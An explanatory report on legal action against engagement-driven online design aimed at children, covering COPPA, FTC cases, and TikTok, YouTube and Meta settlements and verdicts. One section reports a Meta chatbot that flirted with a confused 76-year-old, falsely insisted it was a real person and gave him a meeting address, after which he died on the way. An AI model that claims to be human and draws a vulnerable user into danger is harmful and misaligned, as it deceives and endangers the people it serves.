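Courts have reached different results in suits against Meta over scam advertisements. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit by people who had lost money in investment schemes advertised on Facebook, ruling that federal securities law barred their state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. The judge did not decide whether Meta's software had steered scams to anyone. In September 2026, a German court held Meta liable for fake advertisements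 placed by others and ordered it to remove them and pay damages, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

The European Union has taken the broadest action. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam advertisements properly or do enough to reduce it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to establish who is behind each advertisement and make scams easier to report. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.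 Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

Verifying advertisers would help everyone, including people whose impairment nobody has noticed. Unlike a warning label or a reporting button, it doesn't require the user to do anything.

### A chatbot's invitation

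Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never recovered the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025, he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife booked a dementia screening, but the earliest appointment available was three months away. Horwitz told his story in August 2025, using interviews with the family and a transcript of his Facebook Messenger conversations.

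Wongbandue, who was 76, had been talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta itself had created with the personality of a young woman. His first message was the letter "T", apparently typed by mistake. The chatbot soon began to flirt, although he never asked for romance, and continued after he told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it insisted that it was and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

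On 25 March, he packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his wife hid his phone. The police told the family they couldn't stop him and could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. He fell in the dark on his way to the train and died three days later. Because he was an adult without a guardian, his family had no power to keep him at home, as a parent could with a child.

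Meta disclosed in a notice at the top of the conversation that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the chatbot's name in small type, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Wongbandue evidently had doubts, since he kept asking whether the chatbot was real, but it settled them by falsely saying that it was. Rules that require a reminder every three hours would probably not have helped much, because the transcript was only about a thousand words long.

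Wongbandue's case shows how much a chatbot can harm someone who can't tell what it is, but not that training on engagement made the chatbot flirt. Current and former employees told Horwitz that Meta's chatbot policies reflected its emphasis on engagement, and two people said Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on his reported remarks or on Wongbandue's death.

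After Reuters asked about its internal rules, Meta removed passages that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. It did not change the provisions that allowed chatbots to give false information or engage in romantic roleplay with adults. The rules also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet in person. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates, including one at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Later in August, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, a change that would not have protected Wongbandue, who was 76.

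## How COPPA limits the data behind the objective

COPPA, the main US law on children's data, protects only children under 13, so it could not have helped Thongbue Wongbandue. With some exceptions, it requires operators to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child. It does not stop them from showing toy commercials to a five-year-old or tuning an app to keep her watching. The law therefore affects engagement optimisation indirectly, by restricting the data from which software could learn what works on a particular child.

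Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the FTC put it into effect through a rule in 2000. The rule's current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*. How much protection a child gets depends largely on how the rule defines a few terms.

### Which operators have to comply

COPPA applies to any commercial website or app, or part of one, that is directed to children under 13. The FTC decides this by looking at the whole service, including its subject matter, cartoon characters, music, child celebrities and advertising. It also considers evidence about the service's actual and intended users, such as the company's marketing plans. An app of cartoons about counting clearly qualifies, and its operator has to treat every user as a child, even adults.

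Some services appeal to children but are mainly for older people. The rule calls these mixed-audience services and lets them ask users' ages, then apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. The question has to be neutral, so the form can't start with an adult's birth date already filled in or encourage users to lie. A nine-year-old who claims to be older loses the protection unless the operator learns the child's real age.

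A general service, such as a video site, has to comply with COPPA only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. It has no general duty to investigate its users' ages. This standard made sense for a website that learned a visitor's age from a form, but it suits a recommender system badly. Hilbert and colleagues found that feeds can adapt to a child's behaviour within one session, but it is doubtful whether such adaptation alone would count as actual knowledge.

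The standard also gives companies a reason not to find out whether their users are children. The FTC considered exempting operators that analysed their audience and found that only a small percentage were children. One supporter thought this would encourage operators to do the analysis. The FTC dropped the idea after most commenters opposed it, some because companies could manipulate the figures.

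### What software can use without asking a parent

Software can track a child's habits without her name, using only a persistent identifier, which is a number or code that can be used to recognise a user over time and across different services. Examples are the number stored in a cookie, an IP address or a device's serial number. COPPA treats such an identifier as personal information, so an operator would normally need consent to collect it.

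However, the rule has an exception for "support for the internal operations" of a service. An operator may collect an identifier without parental consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only for certain purposes. These include keeping the service secure, analysing how it functions, personalising its content and showing contextual advertising, which is matched to what is on the screen. They don't include behavioural advertising, which is based on a record of the user's past activity. The operator has to tell parents in its privacy notice that it relies on the exception.

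Suppose the five-year-old from earlier uses a free app made for young children, and her parents have never given consent.

| What the operator does | Does it need a parent's consent? |
|---|---|
| Uses her device number to choose her next video | Not always, but the limit is unclear |
| Shows a doll advertisement beside a video about dolls | No |
| Uses her device number to limit how often she sees that advertisement | No |
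| Shows a doll advertisement because she watched doll videos on another app | Yes |
| Gives her data to an advertising network for the network's own use | Yes |
| Plays a video that contains a disguised advertisement | No, because this needs no data about her |

The limit in the first row is unclear because the rule lets an operator personalise content but forbids it to "amass a profile on a specific individual", except where the permitted purposes allow it. Remembering which cartoon a child was watching is plainly acceptable. Using months of viewing data to predict how long the child will watch each video looks much more like building a profile, but an operator could argue that personalisation requires it.

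Contextual advertising also reaches many of the same children as behavioural advertising. An advertiser doesn't need a child's history to know that she is a good prospect for a doll if she is watching another one being unboxed. Some commenters on the rule told the FTC that contextual advertising increasingly relies on data about individual users and on inferences made by AI, which would make it harder to tell apart from behavioural advertising.

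An operator can also learn from children as a group. It may not need to know anything about any individual child to compare two endings for a cartoon and keep the one after which more children start another episode. On a service made for young children, where most users are susceptible, removing personalisation does little to stop an engagement objective from favouring exploitative content.

### What a parent agrees to

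Unless an exception applies, the operator must get verifiable parental consent. It must tell a parent what information it collects and how it will use it, then make a reasonable effort to confirm that the person who agrees is the parent. A parent can sign a form, make a card payment, call trained staff, submit photo identification and a picture of their face, or answer questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably work out. Operators that don't disclose children's information may use simpler methods based on email or text messages.

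Once a parent consents, COPPA allows much of what it would otherwise restrict, including behavioural advertising. The parent would therefore have to judge in advance what software optimised for engagement might learn from the data. A notice that the app uses viewing history to recommend videos would be accurate whether the software learned that a child liked counting songs or that she couldn't recognise a sales pitch.

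Parents can later review their child's information, have it deleted and refuse further collection, though the operator may then close the child's account. The rule also forbids operators from demanding more information than an activity reasonably requires. Deleting a child's records does not necessarily remove what a model has already learned from them. In a 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over its weight-loss app for children, the FTC required the company to destroy both the improperly collected data and any algorithms derived from it. Such an order still depends on the company having broken the rules on collection.

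### What the amended rule changed

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the rule's first amendments since 2013 and the agency's reasons for them. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

Operators must now get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can therefore let an app use her son's viewing history without letting it share that history with an advertising network. Operators also can't keep children's information indefinitely. They must explain in a written policy why they keep it and when they will delete it. These retention rules should limit how far back the history their software learns from can go. But each operator states its own business need for keeping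 the information, so the rules' effect depends largely on how strictly the FTC examines those explanations.

The FTC dropped a change that would have dealt more directly with engagement. In January 2024, it had proposed to stop operators from relying on the internal operations exception when they used an identifier to contact a child "in connection with processes that encourage or prompt use" of a service. For example, an app would have needed a parent's consent to send a child a notification that her virtual pet missed her.

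Supporters argued that such techniques exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities. Most commenters opposed the proposal, saying it was vague and might prevent homework reminders or messages telling children it was their turn in an online game. Some also thought it exceeded the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) powers or restricted lawful speech. The FTC agreed that the wording was too broad. It said it shared the concern about operators maximising children's engagement, and might use its general power over unfair or deceptive practices against designs that prolong use and increase the risk of harm.

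The objection about homework reminders is a good one, but it supports narrower wording as much as it supports having no rule. One critic complained that the proposal failed to separate commercial features from those meant to help the child, and the FTC could have tried to draw that distinction. Even the original proposal would have let companies send any prompt that a parent had agreed to. It also focused on contact with children, so it probably would have done little about how a feed ranks videos once a child is watching.

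A coalition of state attorneys general asked the FTC to allow personalisation without consent only when the user controls it, for instance by choosing a layout. Personalisation based on what users search for, buy and watch would have required consent, which would have covered most recommender systems. The FTC declined "at this time". Opponents had argued that the distinction was unclear and that personalisation chosen by the operator can benefit children, as in educational products that adapt to a pupil. The agency also left its treatment of contextual advertising unchanged, after many commenters said that such advertising pays for free children's content.

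### Musical.ly and TikTok

Most enforcement cases have concerned companies that collected children's data without asking, so the remedies have addressed that collection. In a February 2019 complaint, described in PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026), the FTC accused Musical.ly, a video app that later became part of TikTok, of illegally collecting personal information from children. Users had to give contact information to register, and until October 2016 the app had a tab that listed other users within 50 miles, whom anyone could message. The company had allegedly received thousands of complaints from parents whose children had joined without their knowledge.

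Musical.ly paid $5.7 million and accepted a court order (a consent decree). It had to take down every video made by a user under 13, and either destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it, according to Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*. The order also required the company to keep records and report to the government for years. None of the reported terms concerned the objective of the app's recommender.

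In August 2024, the US government sued TikTok and its parent company ByteDance for similar conduct. The government alleged that they knowingly let children open ordinary accounts, and that human reviewers spent an average of only five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. It also alleged that the companies ignored parents' requests to delete accounts (Ortutay, *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy*, 2026). TikTok's restricted mode for younger children would have limited data collection, but the government said the company let children bypass it (MediaPost, *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M*, 2026).

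TikTok and ByteDance settled on 21 August 2026, before any court had decided whether the allegations were true. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026), TikTok would pay $300 million at once and another $100 million if a court lifted the Musical.ly order. The government argued that the order was no longer needed because TikTok's American business had new owners and better age controls, and would still have to obey COPPA. If the order were lifted, the government could no longer treat a new violation as contempt of court and would have to bring a new case.

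Fairplay objected that the settlement imposed no new duties on TikTok, unlike the FTC's 2022 agreement with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* finds that the public record supports this contrast. Fairplay also called the $400 million payment a "drop in the bucket" compared with annual revenue, which it put at $33 billion. The payment is about 1.2% of that figure.

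On 18 September, Judge George Wu said he was inclined to refuse to lift the order because the court had too little detail to judge whether the settlement was a durable remedy (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing three days later, he said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department asked him to (Law360, *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*).

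MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the whole $400 million settlement. This appears to overstate the ruling, because the government asked him only to lift the 2019 order, and its motion never mentioned the settlement amount. PPC Land explained before the hearing that a refusal would leave the government with the $300 million and keep the order's reporting duties running until 2029. The refusal therefore preserved some supervision of how TikTok handles children's data, but not of how its feed ranks videos.

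Meta also faced COPPA claims in the states' case over its effects on young users, which it settled on 26 August 2026, according to Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026).

### YouTube and the "made for kids" label

The case against YouTube changed its advertising as well as its record-keeping. In September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle a complaint by the FTC and New York's attorney general. The complaint alleged that YouTube had used persistent identifiers to track viewers of children's channels and show them behavioural advertising without their parents' consent. YouTube had promoted its popularity with children to the toy makers Mattel and Hasbro, while telling an advertising company that it had no users under 13.

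The settlement required YouTube to create a way for channel owners to identify videos directed to children. Since January 2020, uploaders have had to state whether each video is "made for kids". YouTube treats anyone who watches a video with this label as a child, whatever their age. It shows them no personalised advertising and turns off comments and some other features. It can still show contextual advertising and recommend more videos.

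The label applies to the video regardless of who watches it. An adult who plays an alphabet song for a baby sees no personalised advertising, but a six-year-old who watches an unlabelled gaming video on her father's account may see advertising chosen from his history. The label also depends on the honesty of uploaders, who usually earn less from a labelled video. Rebecca Slaughter, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it included no technical check to catch uploaders who mislabelled their videos.

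The FTC later alleged that Disney had set labels for whole YouTube channels instead of individual videos, so some children's videos appeared as "not made for kids". YouTube could then collect data from the children who watched those videos and target advertising at them. In 2020, YouTube told Disney that it had changed the labels on more than 300 videos, including some from *Toy Story* and *Frozen*, but Disney allegedly kept labelling by channel.

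Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million and set up a programme to review the labels on its YouTube videos. It can stop the reviews if YouTube adopts technology that determines the ages of all its users, because the viewer's age would then matter more than the video's label.

### What happened to children's content

Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) used YouTube's change to measure how a limit on targeting affects the supply of children's videos. Their paper, *COPPAcalypse?*, covers 5,066 leading American channels and compares those that made videos for children with those that didn't, before and after January 2020. Relative to the others, the children's channels produced 13% less content, and their creators shifted towards videos for general audiences. Views of the children's channels fell by 22%.

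Production and viewing became more concentrated in the largest children's channels. Johnson and colleagues think this is consistent with YouTube becoming worse at matching viewers to videos, since small channels rely more on being recommended to the right people. The comparison with other channels removes the effects of anything that affected all of YouTube equally, but it can't completely remove the effects of the pandemic, which began soon after the change and may have altered children's viewing differently from adults'.

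In *Ban Targeted Advertising?* (2024), Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer found a similar pattern in Android games for children after Google banned targeted advertising in them in 2019. Developers released fewer updates that added features. The decline was greatest among young companies, those with few other products and those that relied most on advertising. The number of updates is only a rough guide to what children lost. Fewer updates may mean that a game becomes dull or stops working properly, but some updates add new ways to sell.

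These studies support the industry's warning that restricting advertising reduces the supply of free children's content. The losses seem moderate, since most production continued, but they fell more heavily on small producers. Whether children were worse off depends on what disappeared, which a total count of videos doesn't show. Losing 13% of unboxing videos would be very different from losing 13% of good science programmes. The fall in views is also hard to interpret, because some children may have watched less and others may have moved to other videos.

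Such a move could reduce children's protection. If a creator stops making cartoons for six-year-olds and starts making gaming videos for everyone, some of the six-year-olds will probably follow, and YouTube can use more data about them on videos without the "made for kids" label. Creators who earn less from contextual advertising than they did from personalised advertising might also make up the difference by accepting payment to promote toys inside their videos. The two studies don't show how often this happens.

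Parents did gain control over their children's data, and advertisers could no longer track a child across apps to tailor their pitches. That protection has value even if the child never buys anything. But neither study measured whether children recognised more advertising, wanted fewer products or spent less time on content they wouldn't have chosen. The privacy benefits are therefore easier to defend than any claim that the change reduced exploitation.

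Accepting these losses is easier to justify on general services than on apps for preschoolers, where limiting behavioural advertising still reduces the producer's income but gives the child less protection from persuasion. Parents who want to protect a four-year-old from both data collection and sales pitches may do better with an ad-free service, such as the PBS KIDS apps, though such services need another source of funding.

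## Cases against designs that take advantage of children

A company can obey COPPA and still design an app to get a child to spend her parents' money or play longer than she meant to. US authorities have mostly challenged such designs under general consumer law, which bans unfair or deceptive practices whatever data they involve. The FTC enforces the federal ban, and the states have similar laws.

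### What counts as deceptive or unfair

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. It would judge an unboxing video made for five-year-olds by what a five-year-old would reasonably take from it, and a written disclosure that an adult would understand wouldn't help the company much. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

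A practice can be unfair without misleading anybody. Since 1994, a federal statute has required the FTC to show three things:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury

A child's limited understanding matters most to the second condition, that the injury was not reasonably avoidable, since someone who doesn't realise that a button costs money can hardly avoid paying. The first condition, substantial injury, is often harder to meet. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough. An unwanted $50 charge clearly qualifies, but an hour a child spent watching videos because she couldn't recognise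 a sales pitch may not, unless the FTC can connect it to her health.

### The 1978 proposal

The FTC once tried to restrict advertising to young children in general. In 1977, two campaign groups, Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, asked it to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. In a report the next year, FTC staff went further and argued that advertising anything to children too young to understand what commercials were for was unfair and deceptive. They relied on research showing that young children lacked this understanding, and estimated that the average child saw about 20,000 commercials a year.

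In 1978 the FTC asked for comments on three measures:

- a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children under eight
- a ban on advertising the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay to audiences with a significant share of children aged 8 to 11
- a requirement that companies advertising other sugary foods to the older group also pay for health messages

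Broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies fought the proposal, and a *Washington Post* editorial accused the FTC of acting as a "national nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980. It then passed a law that barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for this rule, or for any rule from a substantially similar proceeding on children's advertising. That law is still in force, although the FTC can bring unfairness cases against individual companies. Partly because of this fight, the FTC told senators later in 1980 that it would apply a narrower test for unfairness. Congress eventually wrote much the same test into the statute, and the FTC must now meet it in every unfairness case.

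When FTC staff recommended dropping the proposal in 1981, they still thought the evidence showed that children aged six and under trusted commercials indiscriminately and didn't understand that they were biased. But the staff found no workable remedy. Young children would not understand a disclosure, so only a ban would protect them. Yet young children made up a small share of the audience for nearly every programme. A narrow ban would have covered almost nothing they watched, and a broad one would have removed advertising from programmes watched mainly by older people. The staff also found no accepted way to measure how much a particular food contributed to tooth decay. The FTC ended the proceeding that autumn.

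The FTC staff's practical objection is much weaker for a personalised service. A broadcaster in 1978 had to send the same commercial to everyone watching, whereas YouTube can show an advertisement to one viewer and withhold it from another. YouTube still needs to know which viewers are children, but that is a smaller problem than the one that stopped the FTC.

### Charging parents for what children press

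The FTC's later cases about children's purchases concerned particular features of particular products.

| Company | Design feature at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (2014) | One password entry allowed 15 minutes of purchases | At least $32.5 million in refunds |
| Google (2014) | No password at first, then one entry allowed 30 minutes of purchases | At least $19 million in refunds |
| Amazon (sued in 2014) | No password at first for purchases inside apps | Found liable in 2016; more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds |
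| Epic Games (2022) | Saved payment cards and purchases with a single button press | $245 million for refunds |
| Cognosphere (2025) | Random prizes bought through several virtual currencies | $20 million penalty |
| Iconic Hearts (sued in 2025) | Allegedly fake messages, with a charge to learn who sent them | The FTC filed suit in September 2025 |

In the Apple case, a parent would type a password to download a game or approve one purchase, unaware that Apple would let the child keep buying for the next 15 minutes. One woman reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Joshua Wright, the only commissioner to vote against the settlement, argued that the 15-minute window was convenient for most customers, that few had complained, and that the FTC had not properly weighed the benefits against the harm. His objection concerned the third condition of the unfairness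 test.

Some of the games made it hard for a child to tell when she was spending real money. The FTC's complaint against Amazon described *Ice Age Village*, in which players used coins and acorns to obtain items. They could buy more of both with real money, for up to $99.99 per purchase, on a screen that looked much like the one for spending them. A six-year-old may understand that acorns buy things in the game without realising that getting more acorns charges her mother's card.

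Amazon refused to settle, so a federal judge had to apply the unfairness test. In 2016 he ruled that parents could not reasonably have avoided the charges, because Amazon had labelled the apps free and did not make clear that children could spend money inside them. Refunds did not cure the injury, since customers first had to notice the charge and then spend time getting their money back. The benefits didn't outweigh the harm either, because Amazon could have kept easy purchasing for customers who had knowingly agreed to it.

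The law in these three cases protected the parent, who paid the bill. The FTC had to prove only that the parent had not agreed to the charges, not that any child had failed to recognise persuasion. This made the cases relatively easy to prove but limits how far they apply. If a game shames a child into begging and her father then types in his password, he has consented to the charge, and the reasoning in the Amazon case would not help him.

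Epic Games accepted two orders over *Fortnite* in December 2022, one of which dealt with purchases. According to the FTC, the game's buttons were inconsistent and confusing, and players could buy an item by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or by pressing the button next to the preview button. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency with a parent's saved card without the parent doing anything. Epic allegedly made refunds hard to find, ignored more than a million complaints, and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The order on purchases forbids Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent or locking them out for disputing a charge.

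The privacy order, which carried a $275 million penalty, went beyond COPPA. *Fortnite* matched children and teenagers with strangers and turned on live voice and text chat by default. The FTC alleged that some of these players were bullied, threatened and harassed, and it treated the default itself as unfair. Epic had to turn chat off for children and teenagers unless a parent, or in some cases the teenager, chose to turn it on. This is the closest of the FTC's cases here to the problem of engagement, because it changed how a product works for young users who never change the settings or buy anything.

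### Random prizes and invented admirers

Cognosphere, which trades as HoYoverse, publishes *Genshin Impact*, a game that sells loot boxes, or random draws for rare characters and equipment. Players bought one virtual currency with real money, exchanged it for a second and then a third, and used the third to draw a prize. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that this system hid the real cost and that the company had misled players about their odds of winning. The FTC said some children had spent hundreds or even thousands of dollars. It also accused the company of breaking COPPA, the US children's online privacy law.

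Under the settlement, Cognosphere may not sell loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent. It must disclose the odds and the exchange rates, and let players buy the boxes directly with real money. Adults can use this information to work out what a rare character is likely to cost. If a character appears in 1% of draws and each draw costs $2, a player would spend about $200 on average to get one. Few young children could do this sum, so the parental consent rule matters much more for them than the disclosures.

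Regulators objected to selling children a gamble long before video games existed. In 1934, in *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a company that sold penny sweets with a coin hidden inside a few wrappers. The Court accepted that the scheme was unfair because it exploited children, who could not protect themselves. Because that reasoning depends directly on the customer's weakness, the case is a better precedent for cases about susceptible users than the password cases are.

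Sendit is an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers and younger children. The FTC alleges that its maker, Iconic Hearts, wrote provocative messages itself, such as one asking whether the user would ever date the sender, and passed them off as coming from people the user knew. Users could pay up to $9.99 a week to find out who had written to them, so the alleged trick worked only on those who didn't realise that the company had written the messages. The FTC also alleges that many users thought they were paying only once, and that the app gave some of those who paid false information about the sender. According to the complaint, more than 116,000 users had told the company in 2022 that they were under 13.

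### Verdicts against engagement design

Scrolling doesn't cost children money, so the cases about engagement depend mainly on evidence of harm to health. Individuals and states have sued under negligence law, state consumer law and public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, liable for harming her mental health. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*,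 2026). The award is small for either company, but individuals and school districts have filed thousands of similar suits. If a thousand of them ended in the same award, the total would be $6 billion. The verdict concerns one person and doesn't establish that the products harm most children who use them.

New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases. In the first, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. In the second, decided on 6 August, a judge sitting without a jury found that Meta had created a public nuisance (New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, 2026). He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a five-year fund to repair the damage, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

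The judge found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to hold users' attention (Volack and Zahn, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*). He also found that Meta knew its pursuit of engagement could harm teenagers and did not adequately disclose the risks, according to *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion* in Overturned, a newsletter by a former Meta director who has sued the company. These findings carry more weight than the internal documents that lawyers had quoted in earlier complaints, because a judge made them after hearing both sides.

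The judge's remedies were much more cautious than his findings. He limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricted AI chatbots and required warnings. The time limit is about three hours a day, so it would affect only heavy users. PBS noted that the measures would apply only in New Mexico, that Meta had no deadline for introducing them, and that it planned to appeal. Although the judge ordered Meta to pay for the effects of its features, he declined the state's request to redesign the recommendation algorithms. He also declined to order changes to autoplay and infinite scroll. Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* quotes his reason, which was that this would risk "running afoul of the First Amendment and Section 230".

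### Meta's settlement with 47 states

Most of the other states were also suing Meta, many through the 2023 complaint that cited discussions among Meta's staff about teenagers' impulsiveness. A federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas), the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement With Meta*, 2026).

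Meta will pay the $18 billion settlement over ten years. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments, which leaves roughly $12 billion guaranteed. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the whole amount is about three months' profit for Meta.

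The main terms apply to users under 18:

| Term | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent changes it |
| Forced pauses | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes of total use |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Silent from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
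| Feed and autoplay | An option to switch to a non-personalised feed and to turn off autoplay |
| Appearance and popularity | No filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, and like counts hidden |
| Age assurance | Better detection of users under 18, and removal of those under 13 |
| Auditor | Independent checks on compliance for five years |

The pauses become longer and more prominent as use continues (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*, 2026). If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that TikTok and YouTube should join because teenagers who meet a restriction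 on one app move to another. This is plausible, and it also serves Meta, which would otherwise lose those teenagers' time to its competitors.

The federal judge approved the deal for 29 states on the day it was announced, after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Her approval doesn't cover states that sued in their own courts. Massachusetts, for example, said that it and Meta would ask a state court to approve their settlement. A court can enforce the terms once it has entered them as a judgment.

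Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and because the trial ended early, the court never decided whether the company had exploited young users' vulnerabilities. The settlement also kept some evidence out of public view. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told Jackson she would have liked the trial to continue so the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when.

The auditor may reveal a little of what the trial would have. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor can examine relevant company data and systems and question staff, but cannot see legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta keeps to the terms and how well they work, and Meta could keep to all of them while its feed algorithm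 picked out the teenagers who were easiest to keep engaged.

### What the terms leave alone

Meta can still fill a teenager's feed with what it predicts will hold their attention, unless the teenager or a parent changes the setting. EPIC points out that the settlement lets Meta keep collecting and using behavioural data for this purpose, and argues that the system producing the harm "remains substantially intact". Fairplay praised the night block but told Fortune (2026) it was disappointed that the settlement did not turn off recommendation algorithms by default.

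The alternative feed will probably reach few of the people who need it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few users change a default, and that the option covers only the home feed. The teenagers least able to resist a feed are presumably also unlikely to seek out a less engaging one. Parents can require the alternative, which should help if they know about it and use the controls.

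Rosenblat also doubts that a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, is the right alternative. Users tend to dislike it, and she says it may do little to improve their wellbeing or give them control. She would have preferred to let them build a feed from topics and people they had explicitly chosen. EPIC proposes something similar as the default for everyone, with engagement-driven feeds only for adults who ask for them. Under either approach, a teenager's feed would be based on what he said he wanted instead of what had held his attention, but he could still choose to follow an influencer without noticing that she is paid to sell.

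The two-hour daily limit reduces the extra viewing time Meta can gain, at least from the heaviest users. A teenager who would otherwise scroll for three hours will now stop at two, so a video that would have kept him scrolling for a fourth hour no longer adds to his time on the app. For someone who would normally stop after 45 minutes, an engagement objective still rewards whatever keeps her there until the limit. The limit also does not affect how Meta chooses the videos shown during those two hours.

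The forced pauses might help teenagers who struggle to resist persuasion, since they give them a moment to decide whether to continue. They are unlikely to help someone who hasn't noticed any persuasion, because he will return to the same advertisement knowing no more than before. The settlement requires Meta to find and remove children under 13, so it gives them no safer version of the service. That is reasonable for services that aren't meant for them, but it does nothing about the feeds and games they use instead.

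### Free speech and Section 230

Companies have relied on two main legal defences. Section 230, part of a 1996 US federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment protects speech, and sometimes a publisher's selection of other people's speech, from government interference. Both defences make it easier to sue over a purchase button than over a feed, because a feed consists almost entirely of other people's posts.

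States have answered the Section 230 defence by suing over the design of the product. New Mexico's lawyers based their complaint on how Meta had built and maintained its platforms, and deliberately avoided treating it as a publisher. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts accepted a similar distinction, ruling that Section 230 did not automatically protect social media companies from claims about their own design. Meta also took the issue to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled that it had no jurisdiction at that stage, so the case went to trial without a decision on the issue. The court hearing the appeal in the Los Angeles case may decide whether Section 230 covers such claims.

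The distinction between design and content is easiest to apply to features such as notifications at 3 a.m., which are a nuisance regardless of their content. It is harder to apply to a recommender, because choosing one video over another is both a design decision, since the company wrote the recommender's objective, and a decision about which speech to show. The New Mexico judge evidently thought that even autoplay and infinite scroll were too closely tied to content for him to order changes.

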